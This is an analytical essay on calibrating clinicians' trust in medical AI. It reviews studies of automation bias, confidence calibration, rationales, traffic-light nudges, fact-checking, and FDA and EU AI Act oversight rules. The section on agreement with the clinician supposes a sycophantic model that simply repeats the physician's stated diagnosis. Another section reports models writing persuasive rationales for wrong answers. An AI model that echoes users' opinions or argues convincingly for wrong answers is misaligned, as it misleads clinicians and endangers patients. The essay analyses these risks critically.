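In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that AI working alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, in five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. If they are right, selective trust is the wrong goal for these tasks, because a physician who overrules the AI will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

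Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. If their errors were independent, o3 would be the one who was right in roughly nine of ten cases where only one of them was. The article also describes a randomized trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days with standard care.

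Emanuel and colleagues also rely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were more accurate than the AI, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The calculations from Chanda and colleagues' data fit this pattern, as does an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024). In that trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Chanda and colleagues cite the trial as another case in which physicians with a model did no better than the model alone.

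One explanation for these results is algorithm aversion, the tendency to overrule a program's advice even after hearing that the program is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, about three quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

Some of the comparisons are unfair to physicians. In one, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Most of the evidence also comes from simulated patients, as the essay acknowledges. Two of its four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs a company that provides care with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. However, newer models are more capable than the ones in these studies.

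The argument is convincing for a clinician who is less accurate than the AI and can't tell when it is wrong. Under the decision rule, she should also defer, unless a wrong switch would do much more harm than a right one would do good. But this doesn't make the most trust possible the right goal. A very accurate tool deserves very high trust, so a clinician with calibrated trust would defer to it too. If the goal were maximum trust, she would also have to defer to a tool that was right half the time, as the altered recommendations were in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

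### Unfamiliar patients and missing facts

One reply to Emanuel and colleagues is that an AI may do well on standard cases but badly on unusual ones. Chanda and colleagues gave their models 437 questions based on case reports from 2025 or later, which the models could not have seen in training. Llama 4, the model the physicians used in CORA, answered 62.2% of these correctly with retrieved sources, compared with 87.5% in the study with physicians. A stronger model, GPT-5, reached 80.5%.

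Part of the drop comes from the format, since the newer questions had no answer options to choose from. No physicians answered these questions, and they may also find such cases hard. If physicians were right only 40% of the time, they would still do better to follow a model that was right 62% of the time. The reply works only if unusual cases reduce the AI's accuracy more than the clinician's.

The right amount of trust may depend on the physician's experience. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that models working from admission records diagnosed rare blood diseases about as accurately as physicians. The models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased answers from a model greatly reduced the benefit. So a junior physician might do well to defer to a tool that a specialist should use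 mainly as a second opinion. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features.

Written test cases also give the AI all the information needed to answer. On a ward, the physician may have noticed that the patient winces when he turns his head, or know that he stopped taking his tablets a month ago. If the record doesn't mention this, even a perfect reasoner would get the case wrong. Having information the AI lacks is probably the most lasting reason to overrule it, because the clinician doesn't need to be better at diagnosis.

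Another reply is that better scores on tasks do not necessarily make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points to a randomized trial of a language model in Kenyan primary care clinics. The model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. This is a good reason to demand trials that measure patients' health, but it is weaker evidence against deferring to AI, because the clinicians in the trial remained in charge. Emanuel and colleagues would say that this was the problem.

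### Errors that clinicians and models share

A clinician is most useful as a check on an AI when the two make different mistakes. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians and CORA were both wrong in 44 of the 736 cases, compared with about 27 if their errors had been independent. The physicians' first answers were right in 73% of the cases where CORA was right but only 52% of those where it was wrong, presumably because some questions were hard for everyone.

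This overlap weakens the case for human oversight, because the physician knows least in the cases where the AI needs correcting. It also makes agreement between the two weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

But shared errors are also a reason not to defer everywhere. Two hundred physicians who each misjudge a rare disease will misjudge it in different ways, and colleagues may notice. If they all defer to one model that has the dose wrong, every patient with that disease gets the wrong dose, and no physician records a different dose that might reveal the error. A second model may not help. In the tests HLTH described, several models repeated the same unsafe advice about drinking cold milk. The model could make fewer errors on average than the physicians, but its errors would be more concentrated and could take longer to discover.

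### Skill and responsibility

Clinicians who defer to AI may lose the skills they need to notice its errors. Researchers have already found a decline in skill among endoscopists who had worked with AI during colonoscopies, according to Medical Economics. Emanuel and colleagues use this as an argument for deference, because if physicians get worse while AI gets better, the AI's advantage grows. The same decline can equally be an argument for having physicians keep practicing their skills. Deferring now makes it harder for a hospital to go back, and somebody still has to treat patients when the system is down or recognize that an update has made it worse.

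Selective trust may not preserve physicians' skills. A physician who reads the AI's answer before forming her own gets little practice, even if she often overrules it. To keep her skills, she would need to diagnose some patients without AI, which would reduce accuracy in the short term if the AI is better than she is. Nobody seems to have measured whether keeping those skills is worth the lost accuracy.

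Responsibility is a separate problem. epocrates, in a synopsis of the JAMA essay, notes that regulation and liability are based on the assumption that a human is supervising, and that there is no reimbursement category for care without a clinician. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". Patients may reasonably want a person who can explain a decision and answer for it.

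But a physician can sign a summary without having found its errors. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns in a brief that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. If a physician has to approve more summaries than she can check, she becomes responsible for errors she had no real chance of catching. The responsibility argument therefore supports giving clinicians enough time and information for the checks that matter, but it doesn't show that they should overrule the AI more often.

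### When to defer and when to scrutinise

A clinician can estimate p from the AI's accuracy and her own. For a yes-or-no question on which the two make independent errors, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

p = a × (1 − c) / (a × (1 − c) + c × (1 − a))

where a is the AI's accuracy and c is the clinician's.

| AI's accuracy | Clinician's accuracy | Chance that the AI is right in a disagreement |
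|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 83% |
| 99% | 80% | 96% |

A clinician who is 95% accurate should normally keep her own answer when an AI that is 80% accurate disagrees, unless its output includes a fact she missed. If both are 90% accurate, neither answer should be preferred by default, and a disagreement is a good reason to recheck the patient's record. A clinician who is 80% accurate should normally accept the answer of an AI that is 95% accurate. She should overrule it if she has information it lacks, or if switching to a wrong answer would do about five times as much harm as switching to a right one would do good.

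When an AI is 99% accurate, checking individual answers is rarely worthwhile unless an error would be disastrous. The hospital can protect patients better by testing samples of the output and warning clinicians about the kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which reports a later trial with physicians, describes the aim as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the model's recommendations.

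Errors are rarely independent in practice, so these figures are only a starting point. For CORA and the physicians, the formula gives 74%, but the actual figure was 78%. The accuracies must also be measured on the same task and on similar patients. A tool could be 99% accurate at listing current drugs and 80% accurate at explaining why a doctor stopped one. The same physician should then accept its drug lists and question its explanations.

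CORA's accuracy, for example, applies only to the 45.5% of original questions for which its search found enough evidence. CORA may not do as well on the rest.

### Automation bias in US and EU rules

Regulators in the United States and the European Union call over-reliance automation bias. The FDA guidance of 29 January 2026 defines it as the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because nothing prompted her. A physician who underestimates a patient's stroke risk because the summary didn't mention a TIA has made an error of omission.

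The FDA expects automation bias to increase in urgent situations. It advises developers to explain in plain language how the software works and how it performed in clinical studies, so that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Clinicians could use this information to estimate how often the software is wrong. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods.

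The new guidance is less strict than the 2022 version about software that offers only one recommendation. RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices* reports that the FDA dropped its concern that clinicians may rely too much on such software. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency no longer intends to enforce the rules for medical devices.

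*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, criticizes the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper published by an aerospace institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the concern now has better support, including Qazi and colleagues' trial. The FDA's remedy, which relies on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation, is more doubtful. The physicians who used CORA had the sources in front of them, but when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they still gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

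The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and stop the system. They must also be free to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. The rule protects a clinician's power to overrule the AI but does not specify how often she should use it. It is therefore compatible with a policy of deferring to the AI in most cases, but would be hard to reconcile with an AI that treated patients without anyone able to intervene.

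These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which may not include every summary tool. Their deadlines have also moved back to December 2027 and August 2028, though the duties on human oversight stay the same (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses too much on the companies that provide AI and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also says a duty to enable awareness would be hard to enforce. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had spent 20 hours learning about AI and still did worse with flawed advice, which supports the doubt about awareness. Giving busy physicians more time to check an AI summary might help more than reminding them again that it could be wrong.

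The FDA's and the EU's definitions cover only over-reliance. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice 17 times, but kept a wrong answer after right advice 61 times.

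## What makes clinicians' trust follow accuracy?

Trust follows accuracy when clinicians accept correct output more often than incorrect output. Many measures against over-reliance only make people more cautious, which leads them to reject correct output more often too.

Suppose physicians follow a tool's advice 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. One hospital adds a warning, and the figures fall to 65% and 35%. Another hospital helps physicians recognise the tool's errors, and its figures are 80% and 35%. Both can report that over-reliance fell by 15 percentage points. But if the tool is right in nine of ten cases, the warning makes physicians reject 13.5 more right answers per 100 cases and follow 1.5 fewer wrong ones. Physicians at the second hospital also follow 1.5 fewer wrong answers, but they don't reject any more right ones.

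Judging an intervention requires knowing how it changed people's trust in right and wrong output separately, not just their average trust. The PaperTrail interface and the cards about the risks of language models both lowered people's trust, but neither experiment counted how often people followed right and wrong answers.

### How sure the AI sounds

An AI tool can attach a percentage to its answer or express its certainty in words. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the percentage is wrong. Their 126 participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. Only its average stated confidence differed between the three groups:

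| Average stated confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which people adopted the AI's advice | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Gain in people's accuracy, in percentage points | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

People gained most from the AI when its stated confidence matched its accuracy. They followed more of its wrong advice when it was overconfident and rejected more of its correct advice when it was underconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the mismatch, although they had practised with the AI first.

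Reported trust hardly differed between the groups. Average ratings of the AI's overall capability were 4.9, 5.2 and 5.2, in the order of the table. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have missed an effect of almost 30 points on adoption.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their practice tasks. About three quarters now recognised that the AI's confidence didn't match its accuracy. Those using the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice but rejected more right advice, and their final accuracy did not clearly improve. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 although the predictions were as accurate as before, apparently because they concluded from the wrong confidence percentages that the answers were worse too.

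Recognising cities is very different from practising medicine, but the result suggests that correcting a misleading confidence score works better than warning people about it.

### Good explanations of wrong answers

Language models can also give reasons for their answers. A convincing reason should help a reader accept a right answer, but a model can write an equally convincing one for a wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study in the journal *Radiology* in which Song and colleagues measured how reasons affected readers when the model was right and when it was wrong. Ten readers diagnosed 100 cases from chest images with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions came either from GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases, or from GPT-4o, which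 worked from the images themselves and was right in 27%.

Better rationales led participants to reject fewer correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but also to accept more incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. Both ratios are presumably for each extra point on the study's five-point scale of rationale quality.

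Suppose a reader rejects 30% of correct suggestions and accepts 40% of incorrect ones. With a rationale one step better, the figures become:

Correct suggestions rejected: odds 0.30 / 0.70 × 0.79 = 0.34, or 25%

Incorrect suggestions accepted: odds 0.40 / 0.60 × 1.71 = 1.14, or 53%

She accepts about 5 percentage points more of the correct suggestions and 13 more of the incorrect ones. If every case counts the same, the better rationale helps only when the model is right more than about 74% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy was just above that threshold and GPT-4o's was far below it. The true threshold could be quite different, because the starting figures of 30% and 40% are invented and some readers who accept a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway. But rationale quality clearly doesn't make reliance follow accuracy, because it moves reliance in the same direction whether the model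 is right or wrong.

Two cases show how this happens. In one, a 50-year-old woman had a chest wall mass that was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura. The model suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma, and supported this with a persuasive description of the scan. Four of five readers accepted that diagnosis. In the other case, a man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Three of five readers misdiagnosed it at first, but all five gave the right diagnosis after reading the model's suggestion and its excellent rationale.

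Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept incorrect suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), which would roughly cancel the effect of a rationale one step better (1.71 × 0.54 = 0.92). Readers also did better when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82), though this effect was smaller for experts. The confidence finding is more encouraging than the one about rationales because it suggests that the model's confidence gave some indication of whether it was right.

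AuntMinnie credits the radiologists' descriptions with raising the model's accuracy from 27% to 76%. But the two setups also used different models, so some of the gain may be due to GPT-5.

The form of the explanation may matter as well as its quality. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received no advice, a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The step-by-step argument helped radiologists rely on the advice more appropriately, while the lists made them follow wrong advice more often. This may be because a reader can find the faulty step in an argument, whereas a list of five diagnoses nearly always contains something plausible.

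Fluent writing can persuade even when the content is invented. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in which well-structured abstracts of fabricated research convinced acute care physicians to act on them. Physicians normally use an abstract to decide what to read, and they cannot tell from the text alone that the research never took place. To find out how much of the effect came from the fluent writing, researchers would also need to test the same inventions in clumsy prose.

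Clinicians reject explanations that look wrong. Participants who used AICare, the system for estimating patients' risk, lost trust immediately when it gave weight to a measurement that made no clinical sense. Zhu and colleagues also found that clinicians learned from disagreeing with the AI only if its reasoning was plausible. Otherwise they dismissed the disagreement as a fault in the algorithm. This is a sensible way to catch crude errors, but it misses plausible ones and leads clinicians to reject correct advice that surprises them.

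### Agreement with the clinician

A model that tends to agree with its user makes its own agreement less informative. Suppose a physician is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and a model, judging independently, is right about 90%. If the two agree, the chance that they are right is

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97%

Now suppose she mentions her own opinion in the question, and in half of all cases the model simply repeats it. It then agrees with her in 95% of the cases where she is right and in 55% of those where she is wrong:

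0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55) = 87%

She would still feel confirmed, but the model's agreement has raised her chance of being right by only 7 points instead of 17. The agreeable model would also challenge only 9 of every 20 wrong answers she gives, while an independent model would challenge 18. Her trust in the tool might well increase anyway, because it so often agrees with her.

Many clinicians look to AI output for confirmation. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) observed 12 clinicians working through complex written cases with AI tools. The clinicians readily described the case in detail, but scanned the model's output for a single confirming cue and moved on. They engaged more critically when the researchers changed the setup, for example by presenting the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note before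 giving an opinion.

A clinician can avoid part of the problem by not mentioning her own diagnosis in her question, though a summary may still repeat a diagnosis from the record.

### What word probabilities measure

One way to warn readers about doubtful passages is to use the probabilities that a language model calculates for every possible next word or part of a word (a token) as it writes. These probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not whether the statement is true, so a low one doesn't necessarily mark a doubtful fact.

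Suppose a patient's record shows that her doctors stopped her apixaban. The model might give "stopped" a probability of 40%, "discontinued" 35% and "withdrew" 25%. All three state the same fact, but whichever word the model writes will have a low probability. In medical notes, "allergies" almost always follows "no known drug", so it would have a probability near 100% even in the summary of a patient who is allergic to penicillin. If the summary leaves out a fact, there are no words for that fact and so no probability to check.

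*Confidence Is Not Probability* (2026) reports that token probabilities are a poor guide to whether a clinical summary is sound. Four freely available models wrote 2,000 summaries for 500 tasks built from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. In random pairs of one sound and one problematic summary, token probabilities ranked the sound one higher only 58.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

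The study's alternative was to compare each summary with its source. The ClinTrust scoring system combined 26 measures, including whether the summary covered the record's content, whether its statements followed from the record, whether the numbers matched, and whether the model produced similar summaries when asked again. Of these, only the check on coverage can directly reveal an omission.

ClinTrust ranked 84.6% of pairs correctly when another language model, Codex-GPT-5, had decided which summaries were problematic. Against physicians' judgements, the figure was 69.5% (95% confidence interval 61.9% to 76.8%). To see what this means for a warning on the screen, assume that the scores of sound and problematic summaries follow two bell curves of equal width and that the warning appears below the midpoint between them:

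| Share of pairs ranked correctly | Problematic summaries with a warning | Sound summaries with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 58.3% | 56% | 44% |
| 69.5% | 64% | 36% |
| 84.6% | 76% | 24% |

Verifying summaries against the record therefore helps somewhat, but a physician who relied on the warning would still miss about one in three of the summaries that physicians consider problematic. She also couldn't tell from a single score for a whole summary which line to check.

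It is also unclear what the score should predict. Codex-GPT-5 labelled 93.4% of the summaries problematic, another model labelled 10.5%, and two physicians who reviewed 200 summaries labelled 59.5%. The judges agreed little more than expected by chance. Each physician considered only one of the 200 summaries fully trustworthy, so many must have fallen between trustworthy and problematic. A warning based on the strictest judge would appear on nearly every summary, so it would not help readers decide which ones to doubt.

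Judges may disagree because "problematic" covers errors as different as a missing allergy and a missing knee operation. They would probably agree more if researchers asked about particular errors and how those errors could affect the patient.

### Do accurate confidence scores change what people do?

Even a well-calibrated score helps only if people use it. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues showed lay people predictions from a small neural network. One group of 150 saw the predicted chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 played loan officers, saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay, and rated how likely they were to approve the loan. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome after each one.

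The researchers compared the network's original probabilities with calibrated ones. For rain, calibration cut the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8. Calibration did not clearly change people's trust, and their actions did not follow the predictions more closely.

This is weaker evidence against calibration than it seems. Nizri and colleagues measured how strongly people's decisions correlated with the predictions, and that correlation would have stayed the same even if calibration had made everyone equally more cautious. In the experiment with city photographs, a 10-point difference in stated confidence changed how often people adopted the advice.

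Actions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the probabilities for how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks, high probabilities feel lower than they are and low ones feel higher. Its usual formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is how likely it feels, and γ sets the strength of the distortion. With the study's value of 0.71, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. The researchers therefore reversed the distortion, so that a real probability of 79% appeared on the screen as about 93%.

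Here too, people's reliance changed with this correction while their reported trust stayed the same.

The correction would be hard to justify in a hospital. A physician who has learned to discount the tool's percentages would discount a number that is already inflated, and a physician who used that number in a calculation would get the wrong result. A physician who compared the tool's 93% predictions with her patients' outcomes would correctly conclude that the tool was overconfident. The experiment shows only that people followed the predictions more closely, not that they became better at noticing the wrong ones.

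Nizri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's performance but did not improve their decisions. One reason may be that people can correct the AI only when they have knowledge it lacks. A physician who sees a confidence score of 60% has reason to be careful, but if she has no better idea of the diagnosis, she can do little except look for more information.

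Some clinicians may not want such numbers. Those in Rahdari and colleagues' study disliked probabilistic language and preferred visual displays of the reasoning that they could inspect and compare quickly.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Designers can also change how an answer appears without changing the model. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three such changes when GPT-4o was the newest model. The first added a sentence reminding users to verify the information. The second highlighted uncertain words, in red if their token probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between that and about 61%. In the example above, "stopped" would have been pink and "discontinued" red. The third gave the argument but left out the answer, which users had to work out for themselves.

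The experiment began with 400 online workers, who answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first by themselves and then again after seeing the model's advice, which the researchers had made wrong about half the time. The results for the logic questions, among people whose first answer differed from the advice, were:

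| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Wrong advice includes cases where the participant's first answer was also wrong, so the third column is broader than the usual measure of over-reliance.

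All three changes led people to follow a smaller share of the wrong advice, but only the disclaimer did so without also reducing the share of right advice they followed. The highlighting mostly made people more cautious. The reduction in right advice followed could be due to chance, but if it is real, highlighting would do harm when the tool is good. With a model that is right nine times out of ten, people would follow about 13 fewer right answers and about two fewer wrong ones per 100 disagreements.

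The one-sentence disclaimer would probably work less well in a hospital. The improvement with it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04) in a study that tested three changes on several measures, and there was no improvement in the bean task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every time, and a physician might see the same one on thousands of summaries.

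Effort can keep people from using a model's advice. When the answer was hidden in the bean task, participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves to find out what the model recommended. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share for bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. Many people seem to have decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort, whatever the advice was. A covering physician with eleven patients waiting would presumably decide the same.

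People were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they followed wrong advice or rejected right advice than after they chose correctly. The disclaimer was again a partial exception, since among people who saw it and followed the advice, confidence rose less when the advice was wrong.

Participants who were more frequent users of language models rated the model's advice higher but did not rely on it differently. Participants who saw highlighted words rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, though the answers were the same as in the version without highlighting. Highlighting therefore lowered people's opinion of the tool without clearly helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

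Having people decide before they see the advice is also meant to make them think. It can increase or reduce over-reliance depending on the task, as the experiments with student records and skin photographs showed.

### Information about the tool's accuracy

Clinicians who knew how often a tool was right could at least set their overall trust at a suitable level. They already seem to notice large differences between models. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians rated analyses of nine clinical cases by several language models and by other physicians. They judged models with higher scores on medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to be more capable, but as scores rose, further gains made less difference to their judgments.

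This could mean that physicians don't notice when a good model becomes very good, in which case they would trust the best tools too little. Or their trust may be appropriate, if an extra point on a benchmark of exam questions adds little to the analysis of a real case. The comparison can't show which, because a benchmark score doesn't measure accuracy on the physician's own patients.

The FDA recommends telling clinicians how a tool performed in tests. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, tested a similar approach with 12 fictional patients who had multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Physicians saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, a machine learning model's predictions, and information about the model's quality. They rated the model as more reliable after reading about its quality, but most could not describe how its developers had validated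 it.

The information therefore raised trust without giving most physicians a clear idea of what it was based on. Some may have remembered the conclusion but forgotten the method. But if simply having a validation report reassures physicians, a poor report might raise trust almost as much as a good one. This would be simple to test by giving half of the physicians a report with serious flaws.

A short statement of how often the AI errs on the task at hand may be more useful than a general report. For example, physicians would know what to check if they were told, "In 200 summaries from this hospital, the allergy list was wrong once and the reason for stopping a drug was wrong 30 times."

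### A traffic light for each answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests a general accuracy figure combined with a warning for each case. Qazi and colleagues had earlier found that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. In the new randomised trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

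Physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which was meant to calibrate their overall trust. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, meant to calibrate their trust in that answer. Both were based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

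The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a simple change to the screen can improve physicians' decisions when a language model is often wrong. The gain is about half the size of the earlier trial's effect, in which flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, though the two trials used different models and participants.

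The published abstract gives only the average over all six cases, so it does not show whether physicians became better at telling good advice from bad or just more cautious. At least three patterns would produce the same result:

| Effect of the nudge | Score with wrong advice | Score with right advice | Average in the trial | Average if one answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of all advice | +10.2 | +5.0 | +7.6 | +5.5 |
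| Only errors caught | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| General caution | +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −2.5 |

The figures for right and wrong advice are invented, but they show why the split between the two matters. Half of the advice in the trial was wrong, which favours any measure that makes physicians more suspicious. With a tool that is wrong one time in ten, the same nudge could help a lot, barely help, or do harm.

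The traffic light may do more than make physicians generally cautious, because it can turn green as well as red. A physician who doubts a correct answer may accept it when she sees that three other models rate it highly. The benchmark figure is less likely to have helped, because it described ChatGPT's usual accuracy rather than the accuracy of the altered recommendations.

The light may also work less well on real errors. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and other good models would probably detect many of them. Other models are more likely to share an error that a model makes by itself, like the advice to drink cold milk. The light would then be green for a wrong answer, and physicians who had learned to depend on it might check less than they would without it.

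A hospital that introduced such a light would therefore need to measure how often it is right, as it would for the summaries, and check whether physicians still read the record when the light is green.

### Checking advice claim by claim

*Atomic fact-checking* splits an AI's recommendation into separate claims and links each one to a passage in a medical guideline. A clinician can then check, for example, that a chemotherapy drug suits the stage of the cancer and that the dose is standard, instead of judging the whole paragraph at once. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings of cancer treatment recommendations. Several of the researchers had also worked on such a method in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical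 Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026).

The share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. Trust ratings were on average 0.94 standard deviations higher, a large effect. More traditional ways of making AI transparent raised them by 0.25 to 0.50 standard deviations.

Higher trust could be better calibrated trust. If nearly all of the recommendations were right, a share of 26.9% was probably too low, and clinicians would have gained by trusting them more. But the abstract reports neither how many recommendations were right nor whether clinicians trusted the right ones more than the wrong ones. Suppose that 90% were right, and that clinicians at first trusted right and wrong ones equally. Two very different outcomes would give the same overall result:

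| | Trust before | After, if trust rises everywhere | After, if trust follows accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 26.9% | 66.5% | 72% |
| Wrong recommendations | 26.9% | 66.5% | 17% |
| All recommendations | 26.9% | 66.5% | 66.5% |

In the last column, the fact-checking has the effect a clinician would want. In the second-to-last column, clinicians trust wrong advice more than twice as often with fact-checking as without it. The trial's title and main result concern the size of the increase, which is the same in both columns.

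Showing each claim separately, beside the relevant guideline passage, may help clinicians' trust follow accuracy. A false claim is easier to notice next to a passage that contradicts it, and when a claim has no matching passage, the reader has reason to doubt it. Checking claims is harder with a list of references at the end of an answer, because the reader has to work out which sentence each reference supports.

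However, Chanda and colleagues found that citations that seemed to support an answer were associated with greater acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice. Splitting the answer into claims might not prevent this. Several confirmed claims may even be more persuasive than one reference, because each looks like a separate piece of evidence.

The method also checks claims against guidelines, and a recommendation can agree with the guideline but be wrong for the patient. Suppose a model recommends a standard dose of a cancer drug that the kidneys clear from the body. Guideline passages may support its claims that the drug is the first choice, that the dose is correct and that the treatment lasts six cycles. But if the model missed that this patient's kidneys are failing, none of its claims will mention them, and the fact-checker will have nothing to mark as false.
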